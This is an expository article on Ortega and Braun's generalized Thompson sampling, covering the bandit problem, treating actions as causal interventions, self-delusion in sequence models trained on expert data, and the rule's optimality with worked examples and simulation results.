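# Pedro A. Ortega on generalized Thompson sampling and actions as causal interventions

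## Bandits, Thompson sampling and interventions

Generalized Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing actions in an environment the agent only partly knows. Pedro A. Ortega and Daniel A. Braun developed it between 2008 and 2014, starting at the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering. An agent that follows the rule randomly draws one hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs and acts in the way that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs using what it observes, but never treats its own choice of action as evidence.

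The rule combines a 1933 proposal for testing drugs with the distinction in the theory of causation between observing a quantity's value and setting it.

### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces a machine with several arms, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The player can learn about these probabilities only by pulling the arms, and wants to collect as much as possible over many pulls.

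A player who knew the probabilities would pull the best arm every time. A player who doesn't know them must choose on each pull between the arm that looks best so far (exploitation) and an arm they know little about (exploration). Suppose that arm A pays nine times in ten and arm B six times in ten, and that the player starts with B and wins. A greedy player, who always pulls the arm with the higher estimated chance of paying, will probably stay with B, because its estimate settles near 0.6 while the estimate for the untried arm A remains at 0.5. The player may then never find out how often A pays. Always alternating between the arms avoids this problem but earns 0.75 per pull on average, whereas always pulling A would earn 0.9.

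The mathematician Herbert Robbins made the bandit problem widely known in 1952. He saw it as a simplified form of the question "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience", as quoted in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019).

### Thompson's proposal of 1933

William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, had already encountered this problem in medicine. Two drugs are on trial, nobody knows which is better, and as few patients as possible should receive the worse one. In the usual design, researchers split the patients equally between the drugs and analyse the results at the end. Thompson saw no reason to wait, writing that "there can be no objection to the use of data, however meagre" when a decision has to be made before more data can be collected.

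Thompson's method takes the successes and failures on each drug so far and computes P, the probability that the first drug has the higher success rate. A fraction P of the next patients then receives the first drug, and the rest receive the second. Ortega and Braun (2013) explain in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* that a good drug can look bad for a while by chance, and a doctor who dropped it then would deny it to every later patient. Under Thompson's method some patients still receive it, so its results can recover. The drawback is that a minority of patients may for a time receive the worse drug.

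Thompson was vague about the role of chance. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry recalls that Thompson wanted to assign the next patient by P, or some function of it, but "didn't quite say" that this value should be the probability of the assignment. Randomized clinical trials were not yet established. Later authors made the random draw explicit.

A small case shows how the numbers work. A player begins with uniform priors on two arms, A and B: for each arm, every payout probability between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. The player has pulled B once and won, and has not tried A. The win makes high values for B more credible in proportion to their size, so the probability density for B at the value x is now 2x. If B does pay with probability x, then A, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, lies below B with probability x. Averaging over all values of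 x gives

P(B is better than A) = ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

Thompson's player therefore pulls B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. The probability of pulling B then rises to 3/4 after a second win on B or 5/6 after a loss on A, and falls to 1/2 after a loss on B or a win on A.

The player can avoid computing the integral by drawing one value for each arm from the current probabilities and pulling the arm with the larger draw. As *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains, this selects each arm with exactly the probability that it is the best one. For an arm with r wins and f losses, the draw comes from a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and f + 1. Ortega and Braun (2008) use this form for bandits with any number of arms in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*.

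The draws for all the arms together form one complete hypothesis about the machine. The environment parameter, usually written θ, is the unknown quantity that specifies which of the possible environments the agent faces. For a bandit, θ is the list of payout probabilities. The agent's posterior is its probability distribution over θ given its evidence. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a θ from the posterior and acts optimally for it.

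The method resembles what psychologists call probability matching. People and animals predicting a random event often guess each outcome in proportion to its frequency. This is a mistake for someone who knows the frequencies. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, matching gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent correct guesses, while always guessing heads gives 70 percent. Ortega and Braun point out that Thompson's player does not know the probabilities. Pulling the less favoured arm can therefore be worthwhile for the information it provides.

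Technology companies rediscovered the method in the 2000s, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), and now use it widely, for instance to split web traffic between versions of a page. The same paper simulates a drug trial with true success rates of 0.30 and 0.45, in which the allocation shifts towards the better treatment as results come in. The theory came late, with Agrawal and Goyal (2011) giving the first proof, in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, that the expected loss, compared with always pulling the best arm, grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Most researchers still regarded the method as a heuristic for bandits, a problem for which the statistician John Gittins had already found an exact solution under certain conditions. Ortega and Braun wanted to derive the method from first principles and extend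 it far beyond bandit problems, so they needed a way to treat actions inside probability theory.

### Conditioning and intervention

Ortega's online tutorial *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* introduces the difference between observing and intervening with a barometer, a stock example in the study of causation. Good weather tends to come with high air pressure, which raises the barometer's reading. A person can therefore learn about the weather by reading the barometer, but not by forcing its needle to "high", even though the needle ends up in the same place.

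Some illustrative numbers make the difference exact. Let good and bad weather each have probability 1/2. In good weather the barometer reads "high" with probability 0.8, and in bad weather with probability 0.2. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Reading "high" | Reading "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Good weather | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bad weather | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An observer who reads "high" keeps only the first column. Good weather accounts for 0.4 of the remaining 0.5 probability, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is called conditioning, which means updating beliefs by treating an observed value as evidence about its causes.

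Forcing the needle to "high" requires a different calculation. Each entry in the table is the probability of the weather multiplied by the probability of the reading given that weather. The second factor describes how the weather moves the needle, which it no longer does when someone holds the needle in place. The calculation therefore sets the probability of "high" to 1, whatever the weather. Good and bad weather now each have weight 0.5 × 1, so the probability of good weather stays at 0.5. An intervention sets a variable from outside in this way and so cuts its link to its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the calculus for interventions, and Ortega and Braun use his notation, in which a hat marks a variable that someone has set. P(good | high) is 0.8, whereas P(good | ĥigh) is 0.5. Other authors write do(high) instead of ĥigh.

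The second result depends on a causal assumption that the table does not contain. The same four numbers also come from multiplying the probability of the reading (0.5 for "high") by the probability of the weather given the reading (0.8 for good weather after "high", 0.2 after "low"). The two ways of splitting the table are arithmetically equivalent, but the second, if read causally, implies that the barometer produces the weather. Forcing the needle to "high" would then replace only the probability of the reading and leave the weather's dependence on the reading unchanged, so the probability of good weather would be 0.8.

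| Causal order assumed | Good weather after seeing "high" | Good weather after forcing "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Weather influences barometer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Barometer influences weather | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Taking more passive readings can't distinguish the two rows, because both imply the same frequencies. Ortega and Braun conclude that a joint distribution, the full table of how often values occur together, is not enough for reasoning about actions. One also needs the particular factorization that reflects how each value comes about. An agent that chooses its own actions is like the person with a hand on the needle, and its model of the world has to account for this.

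### From the 2008 preprint to the 2014 article

In their 2008 preprint, Ortega and Braun started from data compression rather than from Thompson's work. Their central measure was relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code built for another. Bayesian updating was already known to keep this number low, on average, for a system that only observes. Ortega and Braun asked what follows if the same aim also governs actions. They nicknamed the idea the "lazy brain principle", meaning that a brain should change as little as possible while it adapts.

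In 2010, Ortega and Braun published a short conference paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, in which they derived the rule for choosing actions and called it the Bayesian control rule. A longer paper appeared the same year in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* under the title of the 2008 preprint, with convergence proofs and tests on bandits and other control problems. Ortega notes in his tutorial that the longer paper never uses the term "Thompson sampling". As far as he knows, the method was first given that name in a 2011 paper by Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li. The connection with the drug trials of 1933 was therefore added to the presentation after the rule already existed.

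The 2013 preprint calls the rule generalized Thompson sampling in its title, and a journal article with the same title followed in 2014. The two texts share their core, and both cover the discovery of causal structure, which the preprint illustrates with two light bulbs and the article with two gene sites. The article has a section on decision-making with limited resources, which presents Thompson sampling as the best an agent can do when searching for the optimal action takes substantial resources. The preprint instead has a section on what happens when two Thompson samplers face each other.

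The test case there is matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails; the first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each agent holds a posterior over how often the other plays heads, draws one value from it, and plays the best response to that value. Starting from uniform priors, the simulated agents settled at an even mix of heads and tails, the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ortega and Braun's mathematical argument shows convergence only once each agent has already put nearly all its probability on the equilibrium, so this one simulated game is their only evidence that agents converge from further away.

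### The general setting

In the general setting, the agent issues an action, the environment returns an observation, and the two continue in turn. Each observation may depend on everything that happened before it, so the setting covers bandits as well as environments where actions have delayed effects. Chance determines θ before the first action, and the actions and observations then follow in time order. The agent's causal model uses the same order, with θ first, which removes the ambiguity in the barometer example, where two causal stories were possible.

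The designer of an agent has to supply three things:

- a prior P(θ), the agent's initial probabilities over the possible environments;
- a prediction model for each θ, which gives the probability of the next observation from the history so far and the latest action;
- a policy for each θ, which gives the probability of each action from the history so far and is ready for use if that θ is the true one.

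In the bandit with uniform priors, the prediction model for a given θ is that each arm gives a reward with the probability listed in θ. The policy is to pull the arm with the highest probability of reward.

The approach differs from standard decision theory in the third item. In standard decision theory, the designer supplies a utility function, which scores every possible course of events, and computes from it a single Bayes-optimal policy that plans ahead across all the environments at once. Ortega and Braun instead require a finished policy for each environment, and the rule applies however the designer obtained it. The designer can optimize a utility function separately for each θ. The 2014 article also mentions learning the policy from a teacher's demonstration, in which case nobody has to write down a utility function. Ortega's tutorial adds behaviour recorded from actual robots and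 the equilibrium strategies of games.

Generalized Thompson sampling requires knowing in advance how to behave well in every environment on the list, and Ortega and Braun concede that computing this behaviour is in many cases intractable. The setting also assumes that the true environment is on the list and that its prediction model fits perfectly. Both requirements are easy to meet for a bandit, because the best policy is obvious once the payout probabilities are known, and the list contains every possible combination of those probabilities. Both are harder to meet for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

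## Why an agent should not learn from its own actions

If an agent knew θ, it would follow the policy made for that θ. When it doesn't, it can mix the policies, weighting each by the current probability of its θ. To update these weights, it has to determine what it can infer about θ from its own past actions. Ortega and Braun answer that it can infer nothing from them, and the Bayesian control rule follows from this answer.

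### Deriving the rule

Two rounds of interaction, with actions a₁ and a₂ and observations o₁ and o₂, are enough to show the derivation. With θ first and the rest in time order, the causal factorization is

P(θ, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) = P(θ) · P(a₁ | θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · P(a₂ | θ, a₁, o₁) · P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂).

The policies supply the factors for a₁ and a₂, and the prediction models supply the factors for o₁ and o₂. The agent needs the distribution of its third action, which is a mixture of the policies:

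P(a₃ | past) = Σ_θ P(a₃ | θ, past) · P(θ | past).

Someone watching an expert who knows θ would find P(θ | past) by multiplying all five factors for each θ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The expert's actions are good evidence about θ, because an expert who keeps pulling arm 3 probably has a reason.

The agent, however, drew a₁ and a₂ itself, without knowing θ. Its actions are interventions, like forcing the barometer's needle, so the calculation replaces the factor for each action by 1, whatever θ is. The observation factors stay as they are, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whether or not the one who chose it knew θ. This leaves

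P(θ | â₁, o₁, â₂, o₂) ∝ P(θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Further rounds only add further observation factors. The actions still appear inside those factors, since the agent must remember which arm produced which reward. It learns from the effects of its actions, as Ortega puts it in *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, and not from the actions.

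Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a statistician modelling a series of measurements. She records the first value, simulates the second with her model, and feeds the simulated value to the data source, which returns a third value that depends on it. She would not count the simulated value as data about the source, because it came from her own model, but she needs it to interpret the third value.

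Summing the mixture over every θ can take too much computation. The agent can instead draw one θ from the posterior, then draw an action from the policy for that θ. This gives each action the same probability as the mixture, which weights the action's probability under each policy by the posterior probability of that policy's θ and sums over all θ. If every policy picks the best action for its θ, this procedure is Thompson sampling. The derivation here uses only probability theory and the calculus of interventions. The 2010 paper also derives the procedure by minimizing relative entropy.

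The derivation assumes that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. This fails in bandits where the agent's own inclination is informative about the outcome.

### One pull in a five-armed bandit

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a five-armed bandit. The best arm, whose number is θ, gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. An expert knows θ but acts a little erratically, pulling the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The agent uses the expert's behaviour as its policy for each θ and starts by giving every arm a probability of 1/5 of being the best.

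Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it conditions on its own pull, the hypothesis that arm 3 is best gets weight 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and each of the other four hypotheses gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The weights total 0.09, so the probability that arm 3 is best becomes 0.03/0.09, or 1/3. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, it omits the middle factor. The hypothesis for arm 3 then gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, each of the others gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the probability that arm 3 is best becomes 0.05/0.65, or 1/13.

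| | Before the pull | After conditioning | After intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that arm 3 is best | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| Probability for each other arm | 1/5 | 1/6 | 3/13 |
| Chance of pulling arm 3 next | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The conditioning agent has become more confident in arm 3 after it gave no reward. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6, and the missing reward divides them by 3, so every losing pull doubles them. Only pulls of other arms can correct the mistake. For the intervening agent, each loss divides the same odds by 3.

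Ortega and colleagues ran both agents three times for twenty rounds each, with arm 1 as the best arm. Across the three runs, the conditioning agent pulled arm 1 in 0, 17 and 1 rounds. It pulled arm 3 nineteen times in the first run and mostly pulled arm 2 in the third. The intervening agent pulled arm 1 in 14, 8 and 12 rounds.

Three runs per method illustrate the two kinds of behaviour but are too few to show how often each occurs. The intervening agent was lucky: over the last ten rounds of its three runs it pulled arm 1 25 times out of 30, whereas even the expert would average 18. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, ran each policy five times on the same bandit and saw the same pattern, with the conditioning agent tending to repeat its actions. The calculation for a single pull is better evidence than either set of runs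 because it doesn't depend on luck.

### The objection that causal language is unnecessary

Ortega and Braun themselves raise the obvious objection that virtually every method of adaptive control treats actions as ordinary conditions, without reference to causality, and works. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error, can model how rewards depend on θ and on the action. After each round it updates the model with the action it took and the reward it got, and it arrives at the same posterior as the Bayesian control rule.

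A reinforcement learning agent avoids treating its own actions as evidence because it never assigns them a probability. Ortega and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, an action is an input that selects which distribution the next observation comes from. The model therefore has no factor P(a | θ) to drop when the agent updates its beliefs about θ.

Standard decision theory avoids the problem in a similar way. If its single Bayes-optimal policy is deterministic, the history determines the next action regardless of θ. The action then has probability 1 under every θ, so conditioning on it has the same effect as intervening.

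A separate deterministic policy for each θ does not have this property. In a two-armed bandit, the policy for each θ always pulls the better arm. An agent that conditioned on its own first pull of arm B would rule out every θ in which arm A is better, before seeing any reward.

The objection is therefore correct for agents that choose their actions by a rule outside the probability model. But the distinction matters for an agent that keeps actions and observations in one model and draws its actions from that model. This design was unusual in 2010 but had become common by 2021, because large sequence models work this way.

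### Sequence models and self-delusion

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items so far, as a language model does with words. Developers can train one on recordings of experts and then run it as an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. If the experts knew something that the recordings leave out, that knowledge is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the actions in the data and their outcomes.

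Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. From records of the boxes opened and their contents, a model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every choice in the records led to a prize. The correct probability is 1/2, which the model would predict if it treated its choice as an intervention. Its error, called self-delusion, is to treat its own action as evidence about the hidden state of the world.

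Vuorio and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that they can't see. A self-driving car that learned from them but doesn't get the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that the road is free of ice.

A language model's actions are the words it generates. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this guess. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

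The correct calculation would use the user's words as evidence and leave out the likelihood of the model's own words. An ordinary language model can't simply do this, because it computes only the probability of the next word given all the earlier ones and has no separate likelihood for its own words to leave out. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if a model's text ends up in the data for later training, it will reinforce the model's errors.

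The problem disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. A model given the prize's location predicts correctly whether it conditions on its actions or treats them as interventions. The problem is also small when observations quickly reveal the hidden state, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical domains. According to Vuorio and colleagues, its size depends on how much of the evidence about θ comes from the expert's choices and how much from the environment's responses. They expect large errors when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy.

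### Factual and counterfactual teaching

In 2021, Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes how the model learns. For each practice run, the trainers draw a θ and show it to the expert but not to the model. The model assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one, and the environment responds to it. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken at that point. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the expert's action, and the run continues from the model's own action. This is called counterfactual teaching because the expert's action never takes effect. For observations, the trainers use factual teaching, in which the penalty depends on the probability the model had given to the actual observation.

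The method works because the model chose the actions in its history without seeing θ, so in the practice runs those actions carry no evidence about θ beyond what the earlier observations already supplied. A model that learns to predict well on such histories learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues prove that training leads to the interventional probabilities if the network can represent them and the training converges.

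The procedure closely resembles DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert says what to do in the situations a learner reaches. DAgger was meant for a different problem, in which small mistakes take the learner into situations that the recordings don't cover. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger. But when θ is hidden, the learner still needs the expert's corrections, however good it is and however much data it has.

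The drawback is that an expert who knows θ must be available throughout training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different θ. More data would not solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

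### Learning without an expert on call

Instead of relying on the expert, the model can practise and learn from the results. Douglas and colleagues use the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price will rise or fall and therefore always makes a profit. A model trained on the trader's record predicts a profit whatever it does. If it then trades for itself, half its purchases lose money. Retraining on these results removes the false prediction, though the model still lacks the trader's knowledge.

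The same retraining helps with a related error, in which the hidden variable is the skill of whoever will make the later moves. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses diamonds or hearts each time. Three diamonds always win, hearts in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/4 win after starting with hearts and 1/8 win with three diamonds. Two thirds of the winners started with hearts, so a model that imitates winners starts with diamonds only 1/3 of the time, even though it would play the rest of the game perfectly. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

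Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates self-delusion, and in their experiments it reduced self-delusion in small sequence models playing simple games. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a language model's answers guide its further training, helps for the same reason. This is plausible, since it also uses the model's own output, but their experiments did not include language models.

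Vuorio and colleagues also let the imitator explore, but they do so to teach it to infer θ from how the environment responds. The imitator then infers θ for each of the expert's recordings, learns what the expert does for each θ, and infers θ the same way when it acts. They also prove that recordings alone can be enough in principle. If θ stays fixed within each recording and the recording is long enough, it shows both how that environment responds and how the expert acts in it. The imitator can then weight each recording by how well that recording's environment explains the imitator's own observations, leaving out the likelihood of the actions, as in the Bayesian control rule. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length in which every situation and action keeps recurring.

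Learning from fixed recordings remains an active subject because earlier remedies need an interactive expert or a simulator, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) add a second kind of hidden variable, which the expert can't see either. In their example, airline staff know the seasonal demand when they set profit margins, but the data omit it. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know about, also affect the final prices. The method assumes that this noise is added to the action and stops having an effect after a known number of steps. History older than that is free of the current noise, so the method uses it to separate the expert's intentions from the noise.

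With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, the method came closest to the expert in a simulated ticket market and beat the other imitation methods in three simulated robot tasks. Plain copying barely beat random behaviour in the ticket market. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did about as well in the ticket market as one that ignores the expert's extra knowledge.

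However, Shao and colleagues aim for the expert's average action given the whole history, including past actions. When the imitator acts for itself, its own actions replace the expert's in that history and again count as evidence about what the expert saw. Their method thus removes the bias caused by the noise, but by the argument of the Bayesian control rule, the risk of self-delusion remains. The method's good scores suggest that this risk mattered little in these tasks.

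Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider doctors who respond to the severity of an illness when the records contain only noisy signs of it. They aim to learn the action the expert would take most often if someone set the recorded state to a given value, averaged over the severities in the population. On partly simulated patient data, their method performed better than plain copying when conditions changed between training and use. The resulting policy uses only the current state, so it can't mistake its past actions for evidence, but it also can't gradually infer how ill a particular patient is.

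### Generating outcomes instead of drawing θ

Sequence models can also carry out Thompson sampling. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) replace θ with a table of the reward each arm would give in each round. Every pull reveals one entry. Before each choice, a sequence model fills in the missing entries one by one, predicting each from the observed and generated entries already in that arm's row. The agent then pulls the arm whose row has the highest average in the completed table.

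If an arm has a uniform prior and has won once, the next entry is a win with probability 2/3. If the model generates a win, the probability of a win in the following entry rises to 3/4, and if it generates a loss, the probability falls to 1/2. Over a long row, the share of wins varies from one attempt to the next exactly as a payout probability θ drawn from the posterior would, so filling in the row is equivalent to drawing θ.

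Conditioning on the model's own output is correct here because the generated entries together form one imagined version of the machine. The agent discards these entries after choosing and keeps only the real outcomes as evidence. The model also predicts only outcomes, not actions, so its own choices can't mislead it the way an imitator's can.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on recommending news articles, where the model could use an article's text to predict readers' interest before anyone had read it. In simpler simulations, the method matched an ideal Bayesian agent. They proved that its expected loss exceeds that of ideal Thompson sampling by an amount that depends on how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. The method needs records of outcomes from many earlier tasks, and the guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as those earlier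 ones.

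## In what sense the rule is optimal, and when it fails

Cai and colleagues measured their method against ideal Thompson sampling, but how good that ideal is depends on the goal. No agent does better than the Bayesian control rule at staying close to the expert for the true environment. However, the rule can collect less reward than a Bayes-optimal policy, sometimes by an exponential margin. Ortega and Braun also defended the rule as the best choice for an agent with limited resources, but their original formula for this covers only special cases.

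### The relative-entropy theorem

The 2010 theorem assumes that the designer has an expert for every θ but doesn't know which θ is true. Ortega and Braun score an agent by its distance from the right expert. At each step, they take the relative entropy between the expert's action probabilities and the agent's, and add the relative entropy between the environment's observation probabilities and the agent's predictions. They sum these over time and average the total over histories and over θ, weighted by the prior. The Bayesian control rule is the only agent that minimizes this score.

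The proof looks at one step after one history. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a. The relative entropy splits into a part that doesn't depend on q and the average of −log q(a) over the expert's choices. Averaging over θ merges the experts into a single mixture, P(a | history), which leaves

−Σ_a P(a | history) · log q(a).

This sum is smallest exactly when q equals P. The agent can set q separately for each history, so the same argument applies to every action. It also applies to every observation, with predictions in place of actions.

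The theorem doesn't independently show that actions are interventions, because the averages in its score already treat past actions that way. If the averages condition on past actions instead, the same proof gives the self-deluding mixture as the optimum, which Ortega and Braun first derive as a naive attempt. The case for interventions therefore rests on the causal argument.

### Expected utility and the two-coin bet

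The score rewards acting like an expert, which isn't the same as doing well. Ortega and Braun show the difference with a bet. Someone throws one of two coins, choosing the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. A correct guess wins a dollar.

The overall probability of heads is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8, so a player who always bets on heads wins 5/8 of the time. A Thompson sampler draws a coin from its beliefs and bets on that coin's more likely side, so it bets on heads with probability 3/4 and on tails with probability 1/4. It wins with probability 3/4 × 5/8 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 9/16.

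The relative-entropy score ranks the players differently. An expert who knew the coin's bias would bet on tails a quarter of the time. A player who never bets on tails gives that choice probability zero, so the penalty is infinite.

| Player | Chance of betting on heads | Chance of winning | Average penalty for the bet, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on heads | 1 | 0.625 | infinite |
| Draws a coin first | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.81 |
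| Bets at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 0.81 bits are the player's uncertainty about which coin it is. Ortega and Braun show in *Adaptive Coding of Actions and Observations* that, in general, a code that treats the experts' actions as ordinary data needs at least as many extra bits on average as the mutual information between the environment and the record, and that the best such code needs exactly that many. This mutual information is the average number of bits the record reveals about θ.

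Unlike exploring in a bandit, randomizing gains the player nothing here, because the throw reveals the same face whatever the bet.

Ortega and Braun give two reasons not to maximize expected utility instead. First, it requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two actions and two observations, 20 rounds allow 4²⁰ histories, or about a trillion. Second, they consider it wasteful to work out an entire policy before any data support the model. This objection is weaker, because a Bayes-optimal policy already specifies how to respond to new evidence, an agent can spread the planning over time, and a Thompson sampler also makes its first draw without data.

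### The argument from limited resources

The 2014 article tries to reconcile the rule with expected utility by putting a price on deliberation. An agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x) for its actions x and searches for something better. The search costs more the further the final probabilities move from the default, as measured by relative entropy. The best compromise between this cost and the utility U(x) is

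p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(αU(x)).

The parameter α is higher when a given amount of deliberation uses fewer resources. At α = 0 the agent keeps its default, and as α grows it settles on the best action. It can search by drawing actions from p₀ and accepting each with a probability that rises with its utility. If one of k equally likely actions is best, a perfectly rational agent needs k draws on average.

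When the payoff also depends on an unknown θ, a second parameter β governs how the agent weighs the possible environments:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · [Σ_θ P(θ) · exp(βU(x, θ))]^(α/β).

As β goes to 0 and α goes to infinity, the agent maximizes expected utility. The sampling version of this search takes α/β accepted draws of θ per action, so perfect rationality requires infinitely many. Ortega and Braun identified Thompson sampling with the case α = β, which needs only one accepted draw.

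In that case the formula reduces to p₀(x) · Σ_θ P(θ) · exp(αU(x, θ)), up to rescaling. For the coins and a large α, it gives Thompson sampling because both coins offer the same payoffs, 3/4 for the better bet and 1/4 for the worse one. It no longer does so when some environments offer larger payoffs than others. Suppose θ₁ has probability 0.9 and rewards only action A, with a payoff of 1, while θ₂ has probability 0.1 and rewards only action B, with a payoff of 2. A Thompson sampler chooses A 90 percent of the time. With equal default probabilities and α = β = 10, the formula gives B a probability of more than 99.9 percent. A positive β describes an agent that has some control over θ, so the formula favors environments where the agent can gain more.

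Ortega and Braun published a correction that rewrites the formula as a mixture of policies. The weight of each θ is its prior probability times Σ_x exp(αU(x, θ)), which is larger in richer environments. The correction also restates the problem so that θ comes before the action. In this version, θ is drawn at random as β goes to 0, and the agent chooses the best action for that θ as α goes to infinity. Together, these limits give exactly Thompson sampling.

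The corrected derivation is sound but supports a weaker conclusion. It describes an agent that chooses its action after θ is settled, whereas a Thompson sampler only acts as if the θ it drew were the true one. The remaining advantage of Thompson sampling is that it needs only one draw. In the coin bet, a player who uses one draw wins 56.25 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for following the majority of three draws and 62.5 percent for the best bet.

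In a bandit, though, extra draws can make the agent do worse. If it averages the payoff of the next pull over very many draws, it acts greedily and may never try the better arm. More draws lead towards the Bayes-optimal policy only if the agent uses them to compare whole plans, including what it would learn along the way, which requires the heavy computation it was trying to avoid. The 2014 article also leaves open how its information costs relate to computing time and memory.

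Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, attribute the method's wide use to its computational efficiency on a broad range of problems. But an agent that only acts on a single draw of θ doesn't learn how probable its chosen action was. Operators of recommender systems need these probabilities to estimate from old records how a different policy would have performed. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, derives exact formulas for them that are efficient to compute.

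### The simulations of 2010

Ortega and Braun tested the rule on ten-armed bandits with payout probabilities drawn uniformly at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. One method they compared it with always pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index, which is the exact solution when the arms are independent and future rewards are discounted geometrically. An arm's index is the fixed payment per pull that would leave a player indifferent between taking the payment and continuing with the arm for as long as it seems worthwhile.

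The rule and the Gittins player earned essentially the same reward per pull in the long run, but the Gittins player did much better early on. Its indices took several hours to compute beforehand, while the rule needed no preparation. A third player, epsilon-greedy, usually pulled the arm with the best record and occasionally a random one. Its share of pulls on the best arm levelled off at about 60 percent. The paper says this player's exploration decayed over time but also says that decay would improve it, so it is unclear how strong a competitor it was.

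The second test used a 7 × 7 grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.5 and moved the agent to a random square. Crossing certain one-way membranes earned a reward of 1. These membranes formed cups that the agent could enter from any side but leave only through the bottom, so it could get stuck in a loop collecting the small rewards. One move in ten did not go as the agent intended. The test compared the rule with R-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for maximizing average reward, run at three levels of exploration.

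In this test θ consisted of the long-run average reward and a value for every action in every square, so the agent could act on a draw of θ without planning. To make drawing θ feasible, Ortega and Braun treated the variation in rewards as normally distributed and used an approximate sampler. Over ten runs the rule averaged a reward of 0.358 per step, against 0.306 for the best R-learning setting. Two of the R-learning settings were ahead at first, and the rule overtook them only after about 125,000 steps.

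Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes*, also tested the rule on 60 randomly generated problems with five actions each. In these problems they could compare it with policy iteration, which computes the best policy from full knowledge of the environment.

| Average reward per step | Bayesian control rule | R-learning, best setting tried | Policy iteration |
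|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.358 | 0.306 | not reported |
| Random problems, 10 states | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.711 |
| Random problems, 20 states | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.691 |

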